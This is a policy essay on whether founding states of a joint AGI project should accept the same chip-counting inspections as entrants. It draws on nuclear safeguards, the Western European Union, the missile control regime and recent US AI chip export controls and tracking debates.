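Investors and journalists make it easier to estimate the total number of chips. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, public statements, analysts' work and media reports, and is most confident in its figures for Nvidia. But for most of its estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. If the estimate for A were that uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 million to 15 million. That range is sixteen times the 500,000 chips that matter here. Adding up many separate estimates might narrow it, but a 5% error would still be hard to detect from public sources alone.

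This kind of visibility also varies between founders. American technology companies publish accounts and have many outside investors, while the Federal Reserve's caution about Chinese data suggests that outsiders know less about China. If the two countries founded a project together, a rule that relied on public information instead of inspections would probably reveal more about American chips than Chinese ones. Entrants would have some evidence about both, but no right to visit and ask questions when the evidence looked wrong.

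### What if the founders train their best models inside the project?

If the founders moved all their frontier training into the project, partners could watch the runs that matter most. Belfield argues that a shared project would also make a separate project of similar size less likely. It would employ many of the people who know how to train frontier models, leaving fewer to work on a secret one.

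Most of the chips would stay where they are even if the AI developers moved. Epoch AI finds that frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. In the invented coalition, suppose A gives half its chips to the project and the partners can account for all of them. If five per cent of the other half were missing, that would be 250,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 117 days. A would have to put 98% of its chips into the project to reduce the number missing to C's level.

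So a founder relying on this argument would need to show that its chips outside the project were doing something else. It would have to declare those chips and let someone check the declaration, which an exemption would have spared it. Openness inside the project would also reassure only the members who could see the project's records. If the founders didn't share those records, C would have to trust them about A's chips both inside and outside the project.

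### When do small stocks matter?

Entrants could cause serious harm without training a large model themselves. For example, chips sent to an entrant could end up in a country outside the project. C's 10,000 missing chips are of little use for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but if twenty entrants like C each lost 5% of their stock to the same buyer, the buyer would have 200,000 chips and could do the run in 146 days. The smuggling estimates suggest that larger losses are possible. If one organisation had gathered all 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate, it could have finished the run in about 44 days. That is an upper bound on the danger, since the estimate covers all chips smuggled into China, where many vendors and brokers deal in them.

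This is a good reason to track chips in entrants, particularly those through which many chips pass, but a weaker reason to exempt founders. If A's records have the same percentage error as C's, A loses track of as many chips as fifty entrants like C, and some of those chips could also go abroad.

Counting chips would not reveal a leak of model weights, and the danger from a leak would not depend on how many chips C has. The risk an entrant poses would depend on whether the project gives it the weights, which Belfield's partnership might do and Forethought's plan would not. If C holds a full copy, the other members have good reason to inspect its security, but the same weights could leak from A. A founder with more sites and staff may have more places to protect.

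Cheaper training does more to weaken the argument that founders are where violations matter most. Small models can sometimes match much larger ones. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which gets results comparable to those of Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That does not mean it took 90 times fewer operations to train, and a few benchmarks do not cover everything a larger model can do. But if a dangerous ability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today needs 10²⁵ in a few years, C's missing chips will be able to produce it in a month:

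| Size of run | A's missing 500,000 | B's missing 50,000 | C's missing 10,000 | C's whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 59 days | 1.6 years | 8 years | 146 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 days | 59 days | 293 days | 15 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 hours | 6 days | 29 days | 35 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 3 days | 3.5 hours |

(The shortest times are theoretical, since a developer could not divide a small run efficiently among hundreds of thousands of chips.)

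The same table applies if training still takes as much compute as it does now but the members agree on a lower limit. C could break the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days with the chips that inspectors missed, so poor checks on C would be nearly as dangerous as poor checks on A. Under Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the founders' chips matter far more.

The choice of limit depends on what the members fear. If they fear that one state will secretly pull ahead of the rest, they should worry most about A, because better algorithms would help A's 500,000 missing chips at least as much as C's 10,000. If they think that any state with a model above a certain level of ability could cause a catastrophe, C's smaller stock becomes dangerous once it is large enough to build such a model, and it matters less that A could have built one sooner. These members need strict checks on entrants,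 but they cannot safely exempt the founders, who could build the same model with a much smaller fraction of their chips.

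## Would states join on terms that founders escape?

A government deciding whether to join a joint AGI project would compare membership with its best alternative. The benefits of membership (B) might include access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and some assurance that other members are not secretly building something dangerous. Accepting checks has three costs. Inspections take up staff time and might expose secrets, which is the cost of intrusion (I). Companies that inspectors visit may lose business to competitors that escape inspection, which is a commercial disadvantage (D). The government also loses status (S) if it publicly accepts a lower rank than the founders. If the best alternative is worth A, the state joins when

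B − I − D − S > A

Nobody can measure these things in the same units, but invented numbers show how reciprocity could affect the decision:

| | One-sided checks | Reciprocal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 10 | 12 |
| Intrusion | −3 | −3 |
| Commercial disadvantage | −2 | 0 |
| Loss of status | −2 | −1 |
| Value of joining | 3 | 8 |

If the founders' companies face the same inspections, a state that joins does not put its own companies at a commercial disadvantage. It still loses some status, since the founders wrote the rules. It gains more from joining because it can find out whether the founders, who hold most of the chips, are complying. The inspections are just as intrusive for the state because the same inspectors visit the same buildings, although the founders might write gentler rules if they had to follow them too.

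A state whose alternative is worth 1 would join with or without reciprocal checks. A state whose alternative is worth 5 would join only with them, and one whose alternative is worth 9 would stay out either way. Reciprocal checks therefore change the decision only for states whose alternatives are worth between 3 and 8.

Staying out can also have a negative value. If the founders stopped selling chips to outsiders, it might be worth −4, and a state might then accept terms that left it worse off than if the project had never existed. It would be signing because the founders had leverage, so its signature would not be evidence that it considered the terms fair.

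Demanding reciprocity is also risky for the entrant, because founders might keep their best work out of a project that exposed it to foreign inspectors, or might not start the project at all. In three older agreements, entrants mostly settled for much less than equal treatment.

### Nuclear safeguards and the voluntary offers

In 1967, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, several states without nuclear weapons complained that its one-sided safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage (Hibbs 2013, *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*). They also worried about industrial espionage. Baker (2023) finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states with a technical lead in an industry seemed especially concerned about losing commercial secrets.

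According to the US arms-control agency's declassified history of the talks (U.S. State Department, 2018), Japan's ambassador said that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing procedures. He feared that the treaty would make those procedures permanent and let the Soviet Union demand inspections of every facility. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian official, said that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return.

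Gaja's commercial worry was more about France than the United States. Italy, West Germany and France all belonged to Euratom, a European organisation that already inspected its members' civilian nuclear material. France had nuclear weapons and did not intend to sign the treaty. If France also escaped Euratom's inspections, Gaja thought it might draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. An American official doubted that investors would move.

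West Germany called the draft discriminatory and wanted Euratom to keep its own inspectors. In November 1967 it proposed that states refusing safeguards should not share in the treaty's rights. American officials thought the Soviet Union would reject the proposal and France would take it as a provocation.

Safeguards could not be fully reciprocal because the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections. As a compromise, Canada offered in September to reconsider its objections to unequal safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept inspections of their own peaceful nuclear activities.

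President Johnson made that offer on 2 December 1967. He said that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Italy's president welcomed Johnson's announcement immediately, and Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called it a significant step towards equal controls.

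The dispute continued despite the welcome. At a NATO meeting on 6 December, West Germany still wanted safeguards to be reciprocal and non-discriminatory, and Italy could not support any of the three drafts under discussion. The West German position softened in the new year. A government spokesman praised the January 1968 draft because, as he read it, the Euratom countries would continue to inspect themselves and the IAEA would verify their work. By mid-March the American embassy in Bonn thought the West German government's attitude had changed, and many of the government's remaining demands were about NATO and protection from nuclear blackmail.

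West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty in 1975, two years after Euratom and the IAEA agreed how to divide the work, and Japan ratified in 1976. Baker notes reports that the nuclear-armed states' offers were critical in easing fears of commercial disadvantage, but the record of the talks supports a more modest claim, at least for the Euratom countries. Johnson's offer made the treaty easier to defend as fair, but it could not address Italy's worry about France, and the Euratom arrangement probably did more to satisfy West Germany.

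### How much did the offers deliver?

All five nuclear-armed members of the treaty eventually signed voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA. According to Hibbs, the American and British agreements in theory gave inspectors the access that Johnson had promised, while the Soviet, French and Chinese agreements were narrower. None gave the IAEA rights close to those it had in states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board approved the American agreement only in September 1976, as President Carter noted when he submitted it for approval at home. By then West Germany, Italy and Japan had ratified the treaty.

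The IAEA then made very little use of its access. Hibbs describes safeguards in nuclear-armed states as extremely limited for nearly half a century, mainly because inspections cost money and would usually have revealed little of value. In 1996 Brookhaven, an American laboratory, estimated that inspecting all nuclear material in the five recognised nuclear-armed states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, across about 875 locations. The IAEA was then using 8,200 for its existing work. For years its policy was to add inspections in nuclear-armed states only if they had a specific benefit or a member state would pay.

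A largely symbolic offer therefore helped governments accept the treaty, though it was not enough by itself. It probably helped most with the loss of status. It did less to reduce the commercial disadvantage, because an American company whose plant the IAEA never selected faced few of the burdens that a West German competitor did.

A similar offer would probably achieve less in a joint AGI project. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons, so inspecting American power stations could not reveal a banned weapons programme. Entrants therefore lost little information when the IAEA did not inspect them. Under the Forethought and MIRI plans, founders would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else, so a violation could take place in an American data centre. If inspectors had the right to visit that data centre but did not, entrants would lack the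 assurance that is one of the main benefits of joining.

A right to inspect founders could go unused because of the cost, even if the founders offered it sincerely. Most of the chips are in founding states, so most of the inspection work would be there. Entrants would need the agreement to fund a minimum number of visits to founders. Otherwise, the inspectorate might spend a small budget on the states that are cheapest to check.

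Offers to accept inspections also did little to address the concerns of governments that objected to the treaty's basic bargain. Brazil complained in April 1968 that the draft lacked an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear countries, and it wanted to keep the right to set off peaceful nuclear explosions. It did not join until 1998. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) also describes resistance in India, which worried about China and Pakistan, and in Australia, whose prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option. Australia ratified in 1973, but India never joined. If an AGI agreement let founders train models that it barred entrants from training, inspecting the founders would not remove the objection to unequal obligations.

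### West Germany's entry into the Western European Union

West Germany accepted a more unequal agreement in 1954, when its alternatives were much worse. The Western allies still had occupation rights there, and France feared German rearmament. After a plan for a common European army collapsed, nine governments negotiated a replacement. They agreed to end the occupation regime and admit West Germany to NATO and the new Western European Union (WEU), according to the U.S. State Department's diplomatic records.

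In return, West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, a promise no other member made. The protocols also barred it from making long-range missiles, strategic bombers and larger warships (FCDO, 1955). Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made the promises in a declaration, and the treaty recorded the other governments' agreement with it. Presenting the promises as West Germany's own decision may have reduced its loss of status, though it did not change the restrictions.

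The WEU council could relax the limits on West Germany's missiles, ships and bombers by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it, but not the limits on atomic, biological and chemical weapons. Hansard (1959), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that the council let West Germany make guided anti-tank missiles in May 1958 and build a training ship of about 5,000 tons that October. A joining state could find unequal terms easier to accept if it had a realistic way to improve them later.

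West Germany ratified in May 1955, and the agreement took effect the next day, according to the Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954).

### Which founders did the WEU inspect?

The checks on conventional weapons were much more equal than the bans. Every member had to report its weapons stocks on the European mainland each year, including tanks, military aircraft and guns larger than 90 millimetres. An Agency for the Control of Armaments could examine budgets and make irregular visits to factories, depots and forces outside NATO's control. Its inspectors had a right to free access on demand. The council judged violations by majority vote, so a founder could not veto a finding against itself, whereas the United States or China could under MIRI's draft.

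The protocols even allowed limits on the founders' nuclear weapons. Once a member began effective production of them on the mainland, a majority of the council would decide how many it could keep there. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden assured Parliament in November 1954 that the rules could control the atomic weapons of all the members (Hansard, 1954).

Britain and France avoided many of these checks in practice. According to Raflik's *Arms control*, Britain got the agency's work limited to mainland Europe by promising to station substantial forces there. The agency therefore could not inspect factories and depots in Britain. Britain also kept it out of British depots on the mainland by arguing that they were NATO facilities. In 1957 Britain decided to withdraw the forces it had promised, but the exemption remained.

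France refused to place its nuclear weapons under WEU supervision. In 1959, it opposed even hiring a nuclear expert, though all the other delegations disagreed, according to CVCE's *Armaments control*, a collection of archive documents. France tested its first bomb in 1960. Hansard (1962) records the British government telling Parliament that the WEU council had accepted French assurances that effective production had not begun, so the question of control did not yet arise. Hansard (1968) shows that the WEU's agency still did no control work on atomic weapons at the end of that year, about four years after French nuclear bombers entered service.

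The founders' delays could also weaken checks on the entrant. A convention of December 1957 would have let the agency inspect privately owned arms factories once every member had ratified it. Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control* records that Belgium, Britain and West Germany had ratified it but the other members had not. The agency therefore could not yet use those powers anywhere, including in West Germany.

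Raflik still credits the agency with restoring trust between France and West Germany, and finds that most of the agency's conflicts came from rivalry between Britain and France. It is hard to know how much the inspections contributed, since France and West Germany were also becoming partners in NATO and the European Economic Community. But West Germany stayed in the WEU despite the founders' evasions. One British member of Parliament had asked how soon West Germany would evade its own obligations in the same way.

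West Germany did look for ways around the limits it had accepted. In 1957 it secretly agreed with France and Italy to cooperate on armaments, including nuclear work. It had promised only not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so it could still help make them in France. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if it counted only the chips inside a joining state's borders, because that state's developers could rent computing power abroad.

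### The missile club

The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members coordinate export controls on missiles and related technology, is a weaker comparison because it has no inspectors. It is still useful because some founders kept weapons that the United States wanted most newcomers to give up.

Seven countries announced the regime in 1987: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan. According to NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, their original concern was missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. From 1993 the Clinton administration insisted that new members, except the five recognised nuclear powers, abandon their offensive missile programmes. According to the Arms Control Association, it worried that the regime would otherwise become a missile technology "supermarket", where a state could join to get technology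 more easily and then use it to build missiles.

Ukraine wanted to join but refused these terms because it would not give up the right to make offensive missiles. Controlling its exports was valuable to the existing members because it had inherited missiles and missile factories from the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association's *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR* describes how Ukraine promised in May 1994 to follow the regime's export guidelines without becoming a member. Ukraine also worked with the United States on an export-control system.

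In March 1998 the United States gave way and let Ukraine keep hundreds of Scud missiles, the type the regime was designed to counter, until the end of their service lives. Ukraine also kept the option of making short-range missiles. It joined that year. Ukraine had already given the founders some of what they wanted by following the guidelines from outside, but they still gave up their main condition to bring it in.

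South Korea won a smaller concession than Ukraine did. In 1979 it had accepted an American limit of 180 kilometres on the range of its missiles, and in the 1990s it followed the regime's guidelines without joining. In January 2001 the United States agreed to raise the limit to 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead, and South Korea joined two months later. The new limit matched the regime's original threshold, so South Korea did not get Ukraine's exemption. It relied on American troops for its defence, which probably made a long dispute less attractive.

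India later joined on better terms than either. It began following the guidelines in 2008 and applied for membership in 2015, but Italy blocked the application that year. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that the members admitted India in June 2016 while it continued to develop its own ballistic missiles.

The founders made these bargains more equal by letting the entrants keep more missiles, rather than by giving up their own. The same could happen in an AGI project if founders refused inspections and a powerful applicant demanded equal treatment. The founders might exempt some of the applicant's data centres, which would remove the applicant's commercial disadvantage and loss of status but leave even more chips unchecked. Other members would then have a reason to object, because equal treatment would have made everyone less safe.

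### What would entrants gain from an AGI project?

International agreements often attract members by sharing technology. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. They suggest that AI agreements could include sharing safe applications of AI. Such benefits would encourage a state to join only if it could not get them as easily without joining.

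Forethought proposes offering profits and model access to outsiders that keep to the training limit. This would help poorer countries and might discourage rival projects, but it would also make staying out more attractive. States would then have less reason to accept unequal terms for a small share of the votes.

The threat of losing imported chips gives states a stronger incentive to join Belfield's chip agreement. A country that depends on those imports might accept one-sided inspections even if it greatly resented them.

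MIRI's draft offers the least commercial benefit, since it would ban the most powerful models for everyone. Its main benefit is the assurance that other countries have stopped too, so reciprocity matters most here. A state that joined but could not verify American and Chinese compliance would give up its own advanced AI without good evidence that it was any safer.

States that join could benefit from checks on each other even if the founders escape them. In December 1967 the American arms-control agency defended safeguards partly on the ground that non-nuclear countries wanted to know what their rivals were doing. Egypt, for example, would remain suspicious of Israel unless inspectors visited Israeli facilities. Two neighbours that feared each other's AI programmes might likewise both accept inspections that the founders escaped. But both would have to join, and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation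 Treaty. Each would also have to see enough of the inspection results to trust them.

Giving entrants a role in running the agreement can also reduce their loss of status. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. These states have included West Germany and Japan, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An AGI project could similarly reserve seats for entrants with important AI industries. A seat would help them more if it gave them access to inspection reports as well as a vote.

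### Which states could refuse?

China has the strongest alternative to joining an American-led project, because it has its own leading AI developers and makes some of its own chips. It might join to restrain the United States, but one-sided checks would give it little assurance that this would work. It would also have to reveal the location of its computing power to a rival. China would probably demand reciprocity or stay out, and a much larger share of the profits might not change that.

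The states that control parts of the chip supply chain could damage a project by withholding equipment or components, but none could easily build the whole supply chain alone, and those in East Asia depend on American protection. Their best chance to demand reciprocity would be before the project began, when the founders still needed their agreement and had not yet written the rules.

They might also be able to obtain inspections through commercial contracts. Hibbs explains that the IAEA inspects a uranium enrichment plant in China because Russia made inspection a condition of supplying it. Some contracts for reprocessing nuclear fuel also require safeguards on plutonium in France and Britain. A government that licensed exports of chipmaking machines could require inspections of the data centres that used the resulting chips, including those in the United States. This right would be narrower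 than one a treaty could provide, and the threat of American retaliation might deter governments from using it. But it would depend less on a founder's goodwill than a voluntary offer would.

India's choice is harder to predict. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and waited to join the Missile Technology Control Regime until it could do so and keep its missile programme. Waiting may work less well in AI if the project's models improve quickly and outsiders fall behind. The large chip importers in the Gulf have less control over their alternatives, which depend on American export rules and on whether China can supply enough good chips.

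Many smaller countries have few AI chips and no company close to training a frontier model. Inspections would burden them little and put few commercial secrets at risk. They might accept one-sided checks for modest benefits, or decide that buying AI services is simpler than joining.

One-sided terms would therefore be most likely to deter the states with the most chips, expertise or control over supplies, although some of those also depend on American protection. A project could recruit dozens of members on such terms and still fail to attract the few states that could build a rival project.

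Timing would affect their leverage too. West Germany took more than seven years after Johnson's offer to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave Euratom time to negotiate with the IAEA. An entrant to an AGI project might not have that long. If the founders were close to building AGI, staying out could become worse for the entrant each month, and it might have to accept a promise of future inspections before anyone had decided which American data centres the inspections would cover.

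## How have states reacted to one-sided tracking of AI chips?

The United States already places conditions on AI chips abroad that it does not accept for its own chips. A foreign buyer may have to get an American licence, investigate who owns its customers, and host visits from American officials. The buyer's government gets no matching right to inspect data centres in the United States.

These controls are the closest current evidence of how states respond to one-sided checks on computing power, but they are conditions for buying chips, not for joining a project. They mostly bind companies, and buyers get no vote over what the United States builds. Many of the countries that face them are not the main target, which is China. The United States has also promised its customers nothing about its own AI development, so they have no such promise to verify. A government that would insist on inspecting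 a fellow member of a project might see no reason to inspect a supplier.

### How do the controls work, and who sees the data?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether to license exports of advanced chips. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and they still apply when an owner resells the chips or moves them within a country.

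BIS can check what happened to chips after delivery. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, describes a visit in June 2025 to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that the United States was investigating for possible evasion of US controls. Officials examined the goods and documents and checked whether the company was using the chips as the rules required. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

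Until recently, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, now requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will supply a large amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

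Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would take nearly 13 months to do 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore covers companies renting far fewer chips than are needed to train a frontier model.

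The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting another senior official. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, as Singapore's ministries noted in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company could therefore be waiting for a licence while an American competitor nearby received its chips. A state entering a joint project would fear the same commercial disadvantage.

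The licence applications and reports go to American officials, so a host government that wanted the same information would have to ask them for it or collect it under its own laws.

### Would location tracking cover American data centres?

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips exported to or moved within a foreign country. Chips that stayed in the United States would be exempt.

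The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's own statement about where its chips are, or a signal from the chip. Rehman objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, not random or short-notice ones.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

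In November 2026 lawmakers were considering adding three chip security bills, including this one, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills and needed only Scott's approval. Location tracking was therefore close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed it.

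### Why did allies object to the diffusion rule?

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Officials would judge an application by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security terms the recipient accepted.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises the rule's tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions. About 120 countries faced caps on chip imports, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips.

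Data centre operators in the middle group could qualify for more chips by accepting extra conditions. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile required them to have a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to do so. They also had to obey American export law, respect human rights and avoid ties to certain military and intelligence bodies.

The tiers split the European Union, putting ten of its 27 members in the top group and 17 below it, including Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops. On the day the rule came out, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some member states and argued that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital minister also objected. The commissioners asked for unrestricted access to chips,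 which would have removed the checks on Europe without adding any to the United States.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. This is unusually direct evidence that lowering a country's status can harm relations with it, though the new administration had reason to stress the faults of its predecessor's policy.

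It is hard to say how much the allies' objections mattered. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry, partners and allies, and American chip companies stood to lose sales. The withdrawal also came before lower-tier countries had to choose between accepting the conditions and going without chips. The episode shows that allies dislike being placed in a lower tier, but not that they would have refused to buy chips on those terms.

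### China and the H20

China reacted to location tracking before any American law required it. In April 2025, the United States stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to meet American export limits, and in July it said it would allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely shutting down chips was mature.

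Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later it publicly opposed building in kill switches, saying hackers could exploit them. The regulator did not publish technical evidence for its accusation.

A chip can report its location without having a way to be shut down remotely. But a buyer who cannot examine the chip's design and software has to trust the seller that no such mechanism exists, and China had little reason to trust a chip subject to American law. If a joint project relied on tracking devices supplied by a founder, joining states might ask to examine the devices before asking to inspect the founder's data centres.

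Sales of the H20 then almost disappeared. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April, before the American ban took full effect. Fear of tracking was only one possible cause of the drop. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia's finance chief blamed both geopolitics and growing competition in China.

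This is the clearest refusal, although it comes from the rival that the controls are meant to restrain. The smuggling estimates described earlier imply that many Chinese buyers still wanted American chips, despite what their government said about security.

The United States has since offered China a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for H200 export licences with case-by-case review.

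### What did the Gulf states accept in return for chips?

The Gulf states are the best example of states accepting tracking in return for benefits. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI partnership and a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

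According to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. This promise matched investment in one country with investment in the other, but it gave the Emirates no right to check how Americans used their chips.

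The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had begun removing Chinese equipment well before then, while seeking closer ties with American companies.

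The Gulf governments evidently thought the chips were worth the conditions. They could afford the investment, and no other supplier offered as many chips of similar quality.

### Southeast Asia and the November 2026 rule

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the November rule by offering to help American officials check on chips in Singapore if they had concerns, according to Tham. He also said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would act against companies that used Singapore to evade them.

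Singapore had its reputation to protect, since it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported global chip revenue but used only 1% of the chips. Most sales recorded there went straight to other countries. Wong expected to manage the effect on that trade and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore. Singapore was offering inspections in the hope of easier access to chips, and it agreed with the United States to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, was also seeking this access.

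Malaysia accepted some conditions and resisted others. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centre operators should comply with the US rule, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the requirements (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and he wanted names and shipping manifests before acting against anyone.

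On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries. But he would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Five days later, The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he had asked two ministers to meet chipmakers because tens of thousands of jobs could be at risk.

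Both governments responded under pressure. According to the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

China, whose companies the rule targeted, rejected it. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

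### Did anyone find another supplier or ask for matching checks?

China has done the most to replace American chips, but it began because the United States restricted sales, so tracking cannot explain the whole effort. There is little evidence that other countries are looking for new suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's insistence on admitting Chinese chip investors keeps Chinese chips available as an option. A country that wanted to switch would need a supplier with enough good chips to spare, and China was still short of them itself.

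No government is reported to have asked the United States for matching declarations or inspections in return for accepting these controls. The closest requests came from Malaysia, which wanted evidence against companies on its own territory, and China, which wanted Nvidia to explain how its chips worked.

Importers may have thought that a demand for similar data on American chips would fail, or would delay their own shipments. They also had little use for the data, since knowing how many chips Microsoft runs in Virginia would not help Malaysia get a licence.

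## What would founders expose by opening their data centres?

States that join a joint AGI project, unlike chip importers, would have promises from the founders to verify. The founders' most serious reason for refusing inspections is that inspectors could steal the project's secrets or help someone else steal them.

### The security case for an exemption

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND called model weights an AI developer's "crown jewels". Algorithms are harder to protect than weights, which are at least stored in a file that the developer can lock up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that algorithms exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

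Those leaks could greatly reduce the computing a state needs. According to the same RAND report, better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state that stole two years' worth of algorithms would need an eighth of the computing. In the invented coalition described earlier, the 10,000 chips that inspectors missed in Entrant C could then match the performance of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a year instead of eight.

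A leak is also permanent, and it would harm the other members as well as the founder. If an outside government got the weights, every member would face a rival with the same model and none of the project's limits. States that join therefore have their own reason to want few people to have access to the founders' secrets.

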